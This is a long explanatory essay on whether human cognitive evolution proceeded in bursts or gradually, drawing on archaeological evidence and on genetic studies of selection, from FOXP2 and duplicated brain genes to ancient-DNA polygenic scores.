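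One site in Kenya supports the case for continuity. Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues (2025), in *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin*, found tools in three layers at Namorotukunan, dated to 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years ago. The climate became drier and more variable over this period, but the toolmakers kept to the same methods and chose their stone with the same care. Hominins may have begun flaking stone much earlier. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the spacing of known sites to estimate a start about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the oldest tools yet found.

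Later changes look less abrupt too. *Technological innovations at the onset of the Mid-Pleistocene Climate Transition* reports greater skill and new techniques in northern China about 1.1 million years ago, in the middle of the period when Paige and Perreault's sequences were growing slowly. Hominins also dug with pieces of bone and horn by two million years ago, flaked large bones by 1.8 million and made bone hand axes by 1.4 million, according to *Technological and functional analysis of 80–60 ka bone wedges from Sibudu*.

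Some of the earliest bone tools are in dispute. In 2025 de la Torre and colleagues reported 27 tools made from elephant and hippopotamus bones at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, about 1.5 million years old. *Earliest evidence of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge (Tanzania)* replies that the scars are mostly short, stepped breaks on the inner surface of the bone, as expected if somebody smashed it open for marrow. A toolmaker would have left cleaner scars on both faces. Bone tools from 400,000 years ago are not in such doubt. People at Castel di Guido in Italy left 98 of them, by the count in *Elephant bones for the Middle Pleistocene toolmaker*.

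The earliest date for fire-making has moved back the furthest. Hominins could use natural fires long before they could light their own, and until 2025 the oldest good evidence of fire-making was about 50,000 years old. That year, Davis and colleagues reported that people at Barnham, in eastern England, had made fire about 400,000 years ago. They found baked earth, hand axes cracked by heat, and two fragments of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint and is rare in that area. One site can't show how common the skill was. But fire-making now appears to be at least eight times as old as the earlier evidence suggested, which places it among the new technologies of the Middle Pleistocene, along with a structure of notched logs in Zambia from about 476,000 years ago.

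### The case for a revolution

In the 1980s and 1990s, many archaeologists thought that the great change in human behaviour came only about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. The Stanford archaeologist Richard Klein gave the best-known explanation, notably in *Archeology and the Evolution of Human Behavior* (2000). He proposed that a mutation about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain, perhaps by making rapid, fully modern speech possible.

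Klein points out that people with skeletons much like ours lived in Africa well over 100,000 years ago. Yet for most of that time, in his view, they behaved much as Neanderthals did, making similar flake tools, rarely shaping bone and leaving no undisputed art. In the Later Stone Age, which began about 50,000 years ago, ornaments and carefully shaped bone tools became common, styles of toolmaking began to differ from region to region, and people spread from Africa across the rest of the world.

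Klein also relied on food remains. At coastal sites in South Africa, earlier people killed many eland, a fairly docile antelope, but comparatively few buffalo and wild pigs, which fight back. They seldom caught fish or flying birds. Later people regularly caught or killed all of these animals, and Klein inferred that they had better weapons and equipment.

Since braincases did not become larger at that time, he looked for a cause in the brain's organisation. He saw no change in climate or population that would account for the new behaviour, so he thought a genetic change was the simplest explanation. One candidate was the gene FOXP2, which affects speech.

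If Klein was right, selection need not have intensified beforehand. The returns on selection would have jumped because a single mutation had an unusually large effect. Even with a very large advantage of 10 percent, a mutation needs about 260 generations, or 6,500 years, to spread through a population of 500,000.

The hypothesis is hard to test with fossils, as Klein acknowledged, because a braincase reveals little about how the brain inside it was wired. Another difficulty is that some populations in Africa had begun to separate long before 50,000 years ago. Their living descendants speak and make art as well as anyone else does, so the mutation would have had to spread among them by interbreeding.

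The British archaeologist Paul Mellars made the case from Europe, where the contrast is sharpest. Neanderthals had lived there for at least 200,000 years when *Homo sapiens* arrived, between about 45,000 and 40,000 years ago. Long stone blades, antler and ivory points, beads, flutes and carved figures soon began to appear at sites there. A few late Neanderthal sites in France also have ornaments, and in *The Impossible Coincidence* (2005) Mellars argued that the Neanderthals must have got the idea from the newcomers. He found it implausible that, after all that time, they had invented ornaments on their own at almost the moment *Homo sapiens* appeared.

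Europe, however, is a poor place to look for the origin of these behaviours. The people who arrived there brought their skills with them, so the skills seem to appear suddenly even if they had developed slowly elsewhere. Mellars himself later placed an important part of the change in Africa, between about 80,000 and 60,000 years ago.

Tattersall and colleagues suggest a different kind of burst, in which the spontaneous invention of language set off symbolic thought in a brain that already had the capacity for it. On this account, the decisive event was cultural. That capacity had evolved for other reasons, so behaviour could have changed quickly without any mutation at the time.

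### Piece by piece in Africa

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued against a sudden jump in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They reviewed the African evidence for each supposedly modern behaviour and found that most were far older than 50,000 years. Blades and ground pigment appeared before 250,000 years ago, and people were collecting shellfish and moving stone over long distances by about 140,000 years ago. The behaviours appeared at different times and in different places, which is hard to explain by a single cause.

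Later discoveries have mostly strengthened their argument. The table includes some of the earliest well-known African examples, with dates that archaeologists have revised since 2000.

| Behaviour | Site | Approximate age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Striking long blades from prepared cores | Kathu Pan, South Africa | 500,000 |
| Wearing shell beads | Bizmoune, Morocco | 142,000 or more |
| Making barbed bone points | Katanda, Democratic Republic of Congo | 90,000 |
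| Making other specialised bone tools | Dar es-Soltan, Morocco | 90,000 |
| Engraving patterns on ochre | Blombos, South Africa | 75,000 |

Klein replied that such finds were rare and that some were in doubt. The barbed points from Katanda, for example, resembled much younger ones and seemed to have no counterparts of their own age. He asked why, if people could make these things 90,000 years ago, almost none of them did. In the Later Stone Age, by contrast, ornaments and bone tools are found at many sites.

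The Katanda points are no longer so isolated. *90,000 year-old specialised bone technology in the Aterian Middle Stone Age* describes shaped bone tools of about the same age in North Africa, and people at Sibudu in South Africa made bone wedges between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago. But Klein was right that these behaviours were patchy. Some also disappeared. In southern Africa, the inventive Still Bay and Howiesons Poort traditions each lasted only a few thousand years, and the Howiesons Poort ended about 60,000 years ago. These behaviours appeared too early for a late mutation to explain them, and a gradual build-up does not explain why people gave them up.

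In *The Revolution That Still Isn't* (2023), Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the evidence region by region and found that innovations came and went at different times in different parts of Africa, with long periods of little change in between. They found no single point at which the full set of modern behaviours appeared, and no steady accumulation across the continent. They think people had similar mental capacities throughout, and that the differences came mainly from how large and well connected populations were. They also give a later date than Paige and Perreault for the start of ratcheting, in which each improvement becomes the starting point for the next.

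The two dates may conflict less than they seem to, because a group can depend on knowledge it could not reinvent and still add little to it for a hundred thousand years.

Few specialists now defend Klein's mutation hypothesis. Klein and Teresa Steele acknowledged in 2013 that the early beads and engravings had convinced most of their colleagues that people of the African Middle Stone Age were cognitively modern. Art from Asia also makes a European origin harder to believe. Oktaviana and colleagues reported in 2024 that a painted scene of a pig and human-like figures on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi was at least 51,200 years old, which is older than any known figurative art in Europe. The painting's date does fit Klein's date for the mutation, if people with the mutation left Africa quickly.

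### What Neanderthals could do

By most estimates, the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated more than 500,000 years ago. Any ability the two shared probably goes back that far, unless it evolved twice or passed between them when they interbred. Neanderthals are therefore a good test of the idea that modern thinking appeared suddenly in *Homo sapiens*.

Stone tools don't set *Homo sapiens* apart from Neanderthals. Paige found that Neanderthals and their close relatives made tools in sequences of 9 to 13 steps, against 7 to 15 for *Homo sapiens* before the end of the Ice Age, with medians of 10.5 and 10. With only six sequences in one group and 11 in the other, he could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the larger sample of 122 collections, Neanderthal sites had a median of 6.5 kinds of tools and cores and *Homo sapiens* sites had 8, although the ranges overlapped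 widely. Paige treats this difference as insignificant, but his test gave a p-value of 0.02, which would usually count as significant.

The evidence for symbolic behaviour is more contentious. About 176,000 years ago, somebody broke off some 400 pieces of stalagmite deep inside Bruniquel Cave in France and arranged them in rings. Neanderthals are the only humans known to have lived in Europe then. Nobody knows what the rings were for, but building them required light, planning and probably several people. They also weaken Mellars's coincidence, since Neanderthals were evidently doing unusual things long before *Homo sapiens* arrived.

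In 2018 Hoffmann and colleagues dated mineral crusts on top of red marks in three Spanish caves to at least 64,800 years ago, which would make Neanderthals the painters. Critics objected that water can wash uranium out of such crusts, making them seem older than they are, and that one old date should not outweigh many younger ones from the same walls. Even if the dates are right, Neanderthals are known to have painted only lines, dots and hand stencils, not animals.

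Neanderthals thus shared much of the technical ability of early *Homo sapiens*, and perhaps some symbolic behaviour. They may still have differed in ways that mattered a great deal over thousands of years but left little trace in their stone flakes.

### Losing skills without losing intelligence

Population size can change technology even if minds stay the same. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, worked out how in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model every member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most fall short, because the skill is hard, but a few surpass their teacher by luck or insight. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be:

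**change in average skill per generation = *b* × (0.577 + ln *N*) − *a***

*N* is the number of learners, *a* is how far the typical learner falls short of the expert, and *b* is how much learners vary. Harder skills have a larger *a*. Average skill holds steady when *N* equals e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577). With fewer learners, it falls a little each generation.

Suppose *b* is 1, and compare an easier skill (*a* = 7) with a harder one (*a* = 9):

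| Number of learners | Easier skill, change per generation | Harder skill, change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.21 | −2.21 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +0.79 |

The easier skill needs about 620 learners to keep improving, and the harder one about 4,550. A population that shrinks from 10,000 to 4,000 will therefore keep improving at the easier skill but gradually lose the harder one, although each learner is as able as before. If the population recovers, the harder skill will begin to improve again. An archaeologist might mistake this decline and recovery for changes in intelligence.

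Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, it had perhaps 4,000 people, with one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. The islanders' ancestors had used bone tools and eaten fish, but both had vanished from the archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argued that isolation had reduced the number of people who could learn from one another, so difficult skills decayed.

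Dwight Read, another anthropologist, disputed this in 2006. He thought the simple toolkit suited the way Tasmanians lived, since hunter-gatherers tend to make elaborate equipment where food is hard to get or the supply is unreliable. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals, shellfish and land animals gave a better return, rather than because they lost the skill through poor copying. It is also uncertain how many of the missing tools were ever used on the island.

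The model depends on the assumption that everybody can find and copy the best expert. If children copy their parents instead, the ln *N* term disappears from the equation and population size no longer affects the average. Krist Vaesen and colleagues raised similar objections to the whole family of models in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). Henrich and others replied that people do learn selectively, and from more than one person.

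Evidence from recent societies is mixed. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies in the Pacific and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools. Collard and colleagues found no such effect in several samples of hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits were better explained by the risks of their environment.

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended Henrich's model in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009). They simulated many small groups whose members sometimes moved between groups. Higher density or more movement had much the same effect as a larger population, because a good technique could spread before the group that had it died out or forgot it.

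They then used genetic estimates of past population sizes to compare regions. Sub-Saharan Africa seems to have been as densely populated about 100,000 years ago as Europe became only around 45,000 years ago. If complex culture needed roughly that density, the model explains why beads and engravings appeared so much earlier in Africa. It could also explain why they vanished, if local populations shrank or lost contact.

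These density estimates are rough because the team inferred them from the DNA of living people, which is a better guide to how many ancestors left descendants than to how many people lived in a place. Klein and Steele tested the idea by comparing shells from rubbish heaps on the South African coast, since heavy collecting leaves fewer large shellfish. Shells from the Middle Stone Age were consistently larger than those from the Later Stone Age, which suggests that few people were collecting them in the earlier period. Those people made their beads and engravings without the large population that the model seems to require.

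But the same shells suggest that the population grew sharply near the beginning of the Later Stone Age, just when ornaments became common. Powell and colleagues would predict this for the later change. Klein would say that the new behaviour allowed the population to grow, and the shells can't show which came first.

The models' results also depend on what they count as improvement. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defined complexity by how the parts of a technique interact, and found that population size then mattered much less. The effect of population on technology is plausible, and probably real in some cases, but it isn't yet strong enough to explain particular events in the Stone Age.

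### What an object can show about a mind

An object shows the minimum ability its maker must have had. Someone who made a tool in ten steps could learn those steps and carry them out in order, and the hafted tools of the Middle Pleistocene show that their makers could prepare several parts and fit them together. But a maker could have learned a technique without being able to invent it, just as a person today can wire a plug without being able to discover electricity. The earliest tools required little ability, since beginners can work out the techniques alone, so their appearance is poor evidence that hominins had just become more intelligent.

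The objects people left behind don't show the upper limit of their abilities. Writing is a little over 5,000 years old, and nobody concludes that people before then couldn't have learned to read. Recent hunter-gatherers made most of their belongings from wood, hide and plant fibre, which nearly always rot. *A 115,000-year-old expedient bone technology at Lingjing, Henan, China* mentions the same difficulty in tracing the first tools made from organic materials. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures made before 600,000 years ago might have required cumulative culture and left no trace.

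If archaeologists have searched only a few sites, failing to find a technique is weak evidence that nobody used it. Suppose a technique was in use all along but left evidence at only one site in ten. It would be missing from all 12 of Paige's early sequences 28 percent of the time, but from all 44 later ones only 1 percent of the time. If it was missing from the early sequences and present in the later ones, it would look like a late invention only because there are more late sites.

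The absence of evidence for a behaviour is more informative when there are many sites, the materials survive well and the behaviour would have been useful. Klein's fish bones come closer to meeting these conditions than most evidence, because he could compare earlier and later rubbish heaps on the same coast. Even there, people may have been intelligent enough to invent hooks and nets but not yet have done so.

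## Do genes record bursts of selection on the brain?

There is little genetic evidence that one late mutation made humans intelligent. Several genes that alter the developing brain arose between about five and two million years ago, at dates too scattered to count as a burst. Geneticists have proposed recent bursts of selection on at least four individual genes, but none of the proposals has held up well. In the last 10,000 years, selection seems to have acted weakly on a great many variants at once, and its strength changed within a few thousand years. DNA provides the least information about the period of greatest brain growth.

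### What DNA can date

Geneticists can date a gene duplication, which leaves two copies of a stretch of DNA, because the copies then collect mutations separately. If each copy changes at one site in two billion per year, and the copies now differ at 0.24 percent of their sites, they separated 0.0024 ÷ (2 × 0.0000000005) = 2.4 million years ago. If the true rate is a fifth higher, the date is a sixth more recent. One copy sometimes overwrites the other, which makes a duplication look younger than it is.

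A selective sweep, in which an advantageous variant spreads quickly, leaves a different trace. The surrounding DNA spreads with the variant, so people end up unusually alike in that part of the genome. *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease* explains that recombination, the reshuffling of DNA between generations, has too little time to separate the variant from the surrounding DNA. A stretch of 100,000 DNA letters breaks up about once in 1,000 generations. A variant with a 3 percent advantage spreads in about 875 generations, so many copies of the stretch survive whole. A variant spreading by chance in a population of 10,000 takes about 40,000 generations, long enough for the stretch to break about 40 times. After a sweep, new mutations slowly restore the lost variety and the trace fades.

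| Method | What it dates | How far back it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing duplicated genes | When the extra copy arose | Many millions of years |
| Comparing people with Neanderthals | Whether a change came before or after the two lines split | About 600,000 years |
| Looking for sweeps in living people | When a variant spread rapidly | About 200,000 years |
| Estimating the ages of variants | When a mutation arose | Mostly the last 2 million years |
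| Tracking variants in ancient DNA | When a variant became more or less common | 18,000 years in the largest study |

Only sweep detection and ancient DNA come close to measuring selection over time, and they miss the first period of brain growth in the fossil record and all but the end of the second. In *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, Whale quotes David Reich, a Harvard geneticist whose laboratory has produced much of the world's ancient DNA, calling the time from one to two million years ago "the most important period in human evolution" and saying that ancient DNA can't reach back that far.

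The other methods date when a mutation arose, which can be long before it became common. With an advantage of 0.1 percent in a population of 10,000, a new variant takes about 18,000 generations, or 460,000 years, to spread to everyone. It may also drift at low frequency for a long time before it becomes useful.

### Extra genes in early hominins

Gene duplications interest brain researchers because one copy can change while the animal keeps the original. According to *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis*, a duplication at first gives the cell more of the gene's product, and one copy may later acquire a new function. The three best-known candidates for genes that helped shape the human brain arose this way, and no other living ape has a working version of any of them.

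| Gene | Estimated date | Effect in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | Copy about 5 million years ago, key mutation later | More of the cells that produce neurons |
| NOTCH2NL | Working version 3–4 million years ago | Those cells keep dividing for longer |
| SRGAP2C | About 2.4 million years ago | More connections between neurons, maturing more slowly |

ARHGAP11B is an incomplete copy of an older gene. In 2015 Florio and colleagues switched it on in mouse embryos, and it multiplied the cells that produce neurons for the cortex. Some of the embryos developed folds in the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice. In 2020 Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys, and the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex.

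The date of five million years is of limited use, though. Florio's team reported in 2016 that the original copy would not have had this effect. A later change to a single DNA letter altered how cells read the gene. Neanderthals carried that change too, so it could have happened at almost any time between the duplication and their split from our lineage.

NOTCH2NL began as a partial, nonworking copy of the gene NOTCH2 in an ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. According to Fiddes and colleagues (2018), DNA from the intact gene overwrote the damaged part in the hominin line three to four million years ago, which made the copy work. In brain tissue grown in the laboratory, the repaired gene delays stem cells from turning into neurons. The stem cells keep dividing in the meantime, so the tissue eventually has more neurons.

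SRGAP2C changes neurons after they have formed. Its protein blocks the protein made by the original gene. Charrier and colleagues found in 2012 that mouse neurons carrying SRGAP2C grew more of the small spines through which neurons receive signals, and that the spines matured more slowly, as they do in people. Schmidt and colleagues (2021) engineered mice to carry the gene and found that they had more connections between distant parts of the cortex and were better at learning to tell sensations apart.

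These dates do not form a cluster. They span 2.6 million of the roughly six million years since the split from chimpanzees, and three dates picked at random from that period would fall at least that close together about 40 percent of the time. The sample is also incomplete, since researchers chose these genes because they were new in humans and active in the brain.

The dates also don't match the growth of fossil brains very well. All three duplications existed by 2.4 million years ago, yet brains hardly grew until about 2 million years ago. SRGAP2C comes closest. If it gave only a small advantage, it could have finished spreading at about the time growth began. But the experiments link it more to the brain's wiring than to its size, and braincases show little of the wiring.

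The experiments show that each gene can affect a brain. They can't show how much of the human brain each one explains, because nobody has tested the effect of adding the gene to an *Australopithecus* or removing it from a person. They also leave open whether such genes spread because intelligence had become more valuable or because the right mutations had finally occurred.

### FOXP2

The most famous claim of a genetic burst concerns FOXP2, a gene that helps control other genes in the developing brain. People with one disabled copy have serious trouble with speech and language, although their general intelligence may be normal. In 2002 Enard and colleagues found that the human version of the protein differs from those of other primates at two places. They also found signs of a sweep within the last 200,000 years. Selection appeared to have spread a gene for speech through the whole species,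 which fit Klein's mutation hypothesis.

The first problem was that Neanderthals had the same two changes. Their ancestors split from ours at least 600,000 years ago, so a sweep limited to *Homo sapiens* could not have been responsible. Some geneticists tried to defend the recent date by proposing that the variant existed before the split and spread later, or that the sweep had acted on a different part of the gene.

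In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) explained the original signal more simply, as a result of which people were sampled. Enard's team had sequenced three short parts of the gene in 20 people. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the main test with 53 complete genomes and checked the result against a second, larger collection.

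The test, Tajima's *D*, compares two estimates of how varied a stretch of DNA is. A strongly negative value means a surplus of rare variants. A sweep can produce this surplus because most of the variation has appeared since then and is still rare. But population growth also produces rare variants, and so does mixing people with different ancestral histories in one sample.

In the pooled sample, *D* for FOXP2 was −1.305, among the lowest 5 percent of values for stretches of that size across the genome. When the team divided the sample by ancestry, the values were −0.57 and −0.66, neither of them unusual, so the sign of a recent burst disappeared. A separate test for older selection was inconclusive (p = 0.68), so selection may still have favoured the two changes in some ancestor of humans and Neanderthals.

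In 2013 Maricic and colleagues proposed another target, a variant in a regulatory part of the gene. Nearly everyone in their sample carried it, and Neanderthals lacked it. But Atkinson's team found the older version in 43 percent of gene copies in one population. Everybody in that population has fully developed language, so the newer version can't be what makes language possible.

FOXP2 is still important, since a gene can be necessary for speech without being the last change that speech required. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* reports that mice given the two human changes to the gene differ from ordinary mice in learning and in how their neurons grow. It suggests that human language may result from many changes in different genes, each with a subtle effect. Common variation in FOXP2, however, doesn't seem to affect how well people use language.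 *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* tested 13 common variants in 812 people and found no association with language ability.

Researchers still report sweeps in other genes related to language. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* examined ten of them and dated all the sweeps it found to after the split from Neanderthals. CNTNAP2 is a frequent candidate, and Neanderthals carry the older sequence in the parts of it that seem to have swept. These claims deserve some caution after FOXP2, since a population's history can produce a positive result in a sweep test without any selection on the gene.

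### Microcephalin, ASPM and TKTL1

In 2005 Bruce Lahn's laboratory in Chicago reported two recent bursts of selection, on the genes microcephalin and ASPM. According to the team, a new variant of microcephalin had arisen about 37,000 years ago and a new variant of ASPM only about 5,800 years ago. Both seemed to have become common too fast for chance to explain. Because mutations that disable either gene cause microcephaly, in which the brain is far smaller than normal, selection for bigger or better brains was an obvious guess.

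The dates were imprecise, with 95 percent ranges of 14,000 to 60,000 years ago for microcephalin and 500 to 14,100 years ago for ASPM. Yu and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2007, when they compared ASPM with the rest of the genome and found nothing unusual about it. Many genes would appear to show a sweep if a researcher examined each one alone.

The evidence against the guess about brains is clearer. The variants did not predict brain size. Lahn's group and others also tested more than 2,000 people for the 2007 paper *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin is not explained by increased intelligence*, and found no consistent link between the variants and intelligence test scores. If selection did favour the variants, it was probably for some other reason.

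The most recent candidate gene is TKTL1. Its protein in most living people differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid. Pinson and colleagues reported in 2022 that the modern version produced more of one kind of neural stem cell in mice and ferrets, and that tissue with the Neanderthal version produced fewer neurons. They inferred that *Homo sapiens* had more neurons in the front of the brain than Neanderthals, although their brains were similar in volume.

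Herai and colleagues replied in 2023 that some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version. Pinson's team defended their findings, and they may well be right about what the protein does to stem cells. But a variant that some people live with today is unlikely to be what separated modern minds from earlier ones. The study also measured what the change does in developing tissue and did not show that selection had spread it rapidly.

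### How old are the variants that affect brains today?

Researchers can estimate the ages of thousands of variants together instead of picking one gene. In *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits*, Libedinsky, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked up the estimated ages of 33,621 variants from 2,500 genome-wide association studies. These studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in people with more of some trait.

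The variants' ages formed two humps. One ran from about 2.9 million to 300,000 years ago and peaked near 1.1 million, and the other ran from 300,000 to 2,000 years ago and peaked near 55,000. The median age was about 500,000 years for variants associated with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and a little under 300,000 years for those associated with the surface area and thickness of the cortex. Variants associated with thinking and with psychiatric disorders were younger than other variants of similar frequency.

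It is tempting to match the humps to the first *Homo* and the first modern humans, as the team does with some caution. But the humps include variants for every sort of trait, eye shape and cancer among them, and two humps could appear without a burst of anything. In 1973 Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta worked out how old a variant with no effect on fitness should be, on average, if a fraction *x* of gene copies carry it:

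**average age in generations = −4*N* × *x* × ln(*x*) ÷ (1 − *x*)**

For an effective population (*N*) of 10,000 and generations of 25 years, the formula gives these ages:

| Share of gene copies with the variant | Average age in years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 47,000 |
| 10% | 256,000 |
| 50% | 693,000 |
| 90% | 948,000 |

Rare variants tend to be younger than common ones, regardless of their function. This link between rarity and age probably accounts for much of the pattern, since the recent hump contains about 60 percent of the rarer variants in the sample and the older hump contains about 85 percent of the most common ones.

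Libedinsky and colleagues allowed for frequency when they compared traits, so frequency doesn't explain why the cognitive variants are relatively young. They suggest that these variants became common faster, perhaps because selection favoured them. But the variants could also be young because they are slightly harmful. Takeo Maruyama showed in 1974 that a harmful variant at a given frequency is younger on average than a neutral one, because it must have reached that frequency quickly, before selection could remove it. In the Libedinsky data, the genes that tolerate damage least also contain younger variants, as expected if selection keeps removing harmful changes. The ages alone can't show which explanation is right.

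A bigger limitation for the question of human origins is that association studies can only find variants that still differ between people. If a mutation enlarged the hominin brain and then spread to everyone, as ARHGAP11B did, these studies can't detect it. Libedinsky and colleagues say that their variants relate to differences in brain size between individuals today, not to the expansion of the brain over time, so their study is best read as a history of present-day variation. About 90 percent of the association data also comes from people of European ancestry.

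### Did selection speed up recently?

*Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), by John Hawks and colleagues, concluded that adaptive evolution had sped up enormously over the last 40,000 years. The team searched 3.9 million variants in 270 people for long, unbroken stretches of DNA around variants that were becoming more common. Most of the variants that selection appeared to be spreading were young.

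Their explanation was that a larger population produces more mutations, so it did not require stronger selection on any trait. Any particular change to one DNA letter occurs about once in 80 million gene copies. In a population of 10,000 people, who carry 20,000 copies, that is about once every 4,000 generations, or 100,000 years, compared with about once every four generations in a population of 10 million. If a shortage of useful mutations was limiting evolution, population growth would have sped up adaptation even under constant selection pressure.

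The method could be finding young sweeps only because old ones have finished and faded. The mutation with a 3 percent advantage goes from one-tenth to nine-tenths of the population between about 9,000 and 13,000 years after it first appears. If such mutations had arisen at a steady rate for a million years, a test that detects only half-finished sweeps would date every sweep it found to that narrow period. Hawks's team knew about this problem and calculated that a steady rate high enough to explain so many recent sweeps would also have left people with far less genetic variety, and far more adaptive differences from chimpanzees, than they have.

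That reply depends on the recent sweeps being real. Four years later, Hernandez and colleagues looked for the dips in genetic variety that completed sweeps should leave around genetic changes that alter proteins. The dips were no deeper there than around changes that don't, which suggests that classic sweeps were rare over roughly the past 250,000 years. Many of the signals taken as evidence of the acceleration could then have come from chance and migration.

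Ancient DNA allows a more direct test, because researchers can track how common a variant was over time. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) combined DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years with DNA from 6,438 living people. Of the 15,836, 10,016 were newly sequenced. Earlier studies of this kind had found selection at no more than 21 places in the genome.

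The main obstacle is migration. When newcomers replace much of a population, thousands of variants change frequency at once without any selection. The team therefore used each person's genetic similarity to everyone else to predict how common a variant should be in that person's population, and asked whether the date improved the prediction:

**ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = baseline + *s* × *t* + effect of ancestry**

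Here *p* is the variant's frequency, *t* is time in units of two generations (58 years) and *s* is the strength of selection. The median *s* was 0.86 percent. A variant that started at a frequency of 10 percent and had this advantage for 10,000 years would reach about 33 percent.

The team found 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99 percent. With a looser threshold, they estimate at least 3,800 roughly independent cases. Even so, directional selection accounts for only about 2 percent of all the changes in frequency. The rest came mainly from migration and chance.

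The strongest signals of selection are concentrated in genes for immunity, where Reich and his colleagues found several times as many as expected. They found no such excess for mental and psychiatric traits. They think this is because so many genes influence the brain, each very slightly, that selection on any one of them is too weak to detect.

If so many variants had been under steady selection of this strength for tens of thousands of years, many would have spread to the whole population by now, but hardly any have. Akbari and colleagues conclude that selection on particular variants has changed over time, and they can sometimes observe the change. For example, a variant of the immune gene TYK2 that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis became more common from about 9,000 to 3,000 years ago, then declined. About two-thirds of the favoured variants also seem far too old to have been under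 this selection since they arose.

This last result partly undercuts the population-growth explanation. If most of the favoured variants already existed, recent adaptation did not have to wait for new mutations. A change in what selection favoured better explains why those variants spread, and farming, crowding and new diseases are plausible causes of that change.

Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, agree that the strength of selection often changed. They studied 7,244 ancient and living people from five regions and found only 31 clear signals of selection. In Europe, selection for the variant that lets adults digest milk was strong until about 100 generations ago and then weakened. Complete sweeps were again rare. The difference between their 31 signals and the larger study's 479 is smaller than it looks, because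 they had only about a 50 percent chance of detecting even a 2 percent advantage, which is more than twice the median advantage in the larger study.

Some researchers doubt the larger number. Akbari's team could not use the standard statistical threshold, because their raw test scores were inflated nearly fivefold. They set a new one at the point where a variant's likelihood of affecting some measured trait stopped rising with its score. Sasha Gusev, another Harvard geneticist, told The New York Times (2026) that the findings "still require a leap of faith". Graham Coop of the University of California, Davis, thought the evidence weakened once the count went from hundreds to thousands. Hawks called the scale of the work astounding.

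### What polygenic scores can and cannot measure

Selection on a trait influenced by thousands of genes should slightly shift the frequencies of variants in all of them. To look for this, Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, weighting each by its apparent effect on a trait in living people. They tested 563 sets of association results, and 44 showed a trend in all three tests.

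One of the 44 was performance on intelligence tests. Its score rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years (standard error 0.12). The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12. These trends were spread so widely over the genome that the team had to remove between 449 and 1,056 places before they disappeared.

The rise was uneven. Reich said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* that selection on the score for intelligence tests was strongest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at two standard deviations per 10,000 years. At that rate, the score would rise by 0.4 standard deviations in 2,000 years, more than half of the whole rise. He saw no sign of selection on the score in the last 2,000 years.

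There are good reasons to doubt that the score tracked cognitive ability. If it did, this finding would be the best available evidence against the premise that selection pressure was constant, at least over a short period.

The trait a genetic variant is linked to today may not be the one selection acted on, and smoking is the clearest example. Variants that raise the chance of smoking have become rarer over 10,000 years, according to The New York Times, but Europeans have had tobacco for only about 460 years, so selection must have acted on something else those variants affect. Years of schooling and intelligence-test scores have the same problem, since there were no schools or tests for most of the period. Akbari and colleagues also found that the variants behind these scores overlap heavily with variants that affect weight and the risk of diabetes. Reich suggests that the shared trait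 might be something like a tendency to defer gratification, but he calls this speculation.

When the team split the schooling score into a cognitive and a non-cognitive part, both rose, and the team could not tell the two trends apart. The score for brain volume showed no trend. This does not support a genetic explanation for the brain's recent shrinkage, and it means that selection probably favoured something other than brain size.

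The association studies can also be biased. If people with some ancestry happen to be better off for historical reasons, variants that are common among them will appear to increase schooling even if they have no effect on it. Each error is tiny, but a score adds hundreds of them together. Akbari and colleagues, for example, first found an apparently overwhelming trend in the score for height, but it vanished when they corrected for ancestry.

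Akbari's team also checked the schooling score using genetic effects on schooling measured in East Asia. These gave the same trend in the West Eurasian data, which makes a shared bias unlikely. Effects measured within families, where siblings have the same ancestry, gave only weak evidence of the trend (p-values from 0.015 to 0.029, before allowing for the number of traits tested). Iain Mathieson, who led Reich's first study of this kind and now works at the University of Pennsylvania, told The New York Times that he was less convinced by these trends than by the 479 individual places in the genome. His study with Colbran interprets type 2 diabetes as a trait that selection has held steady, while Akbari's team sees selection against it.

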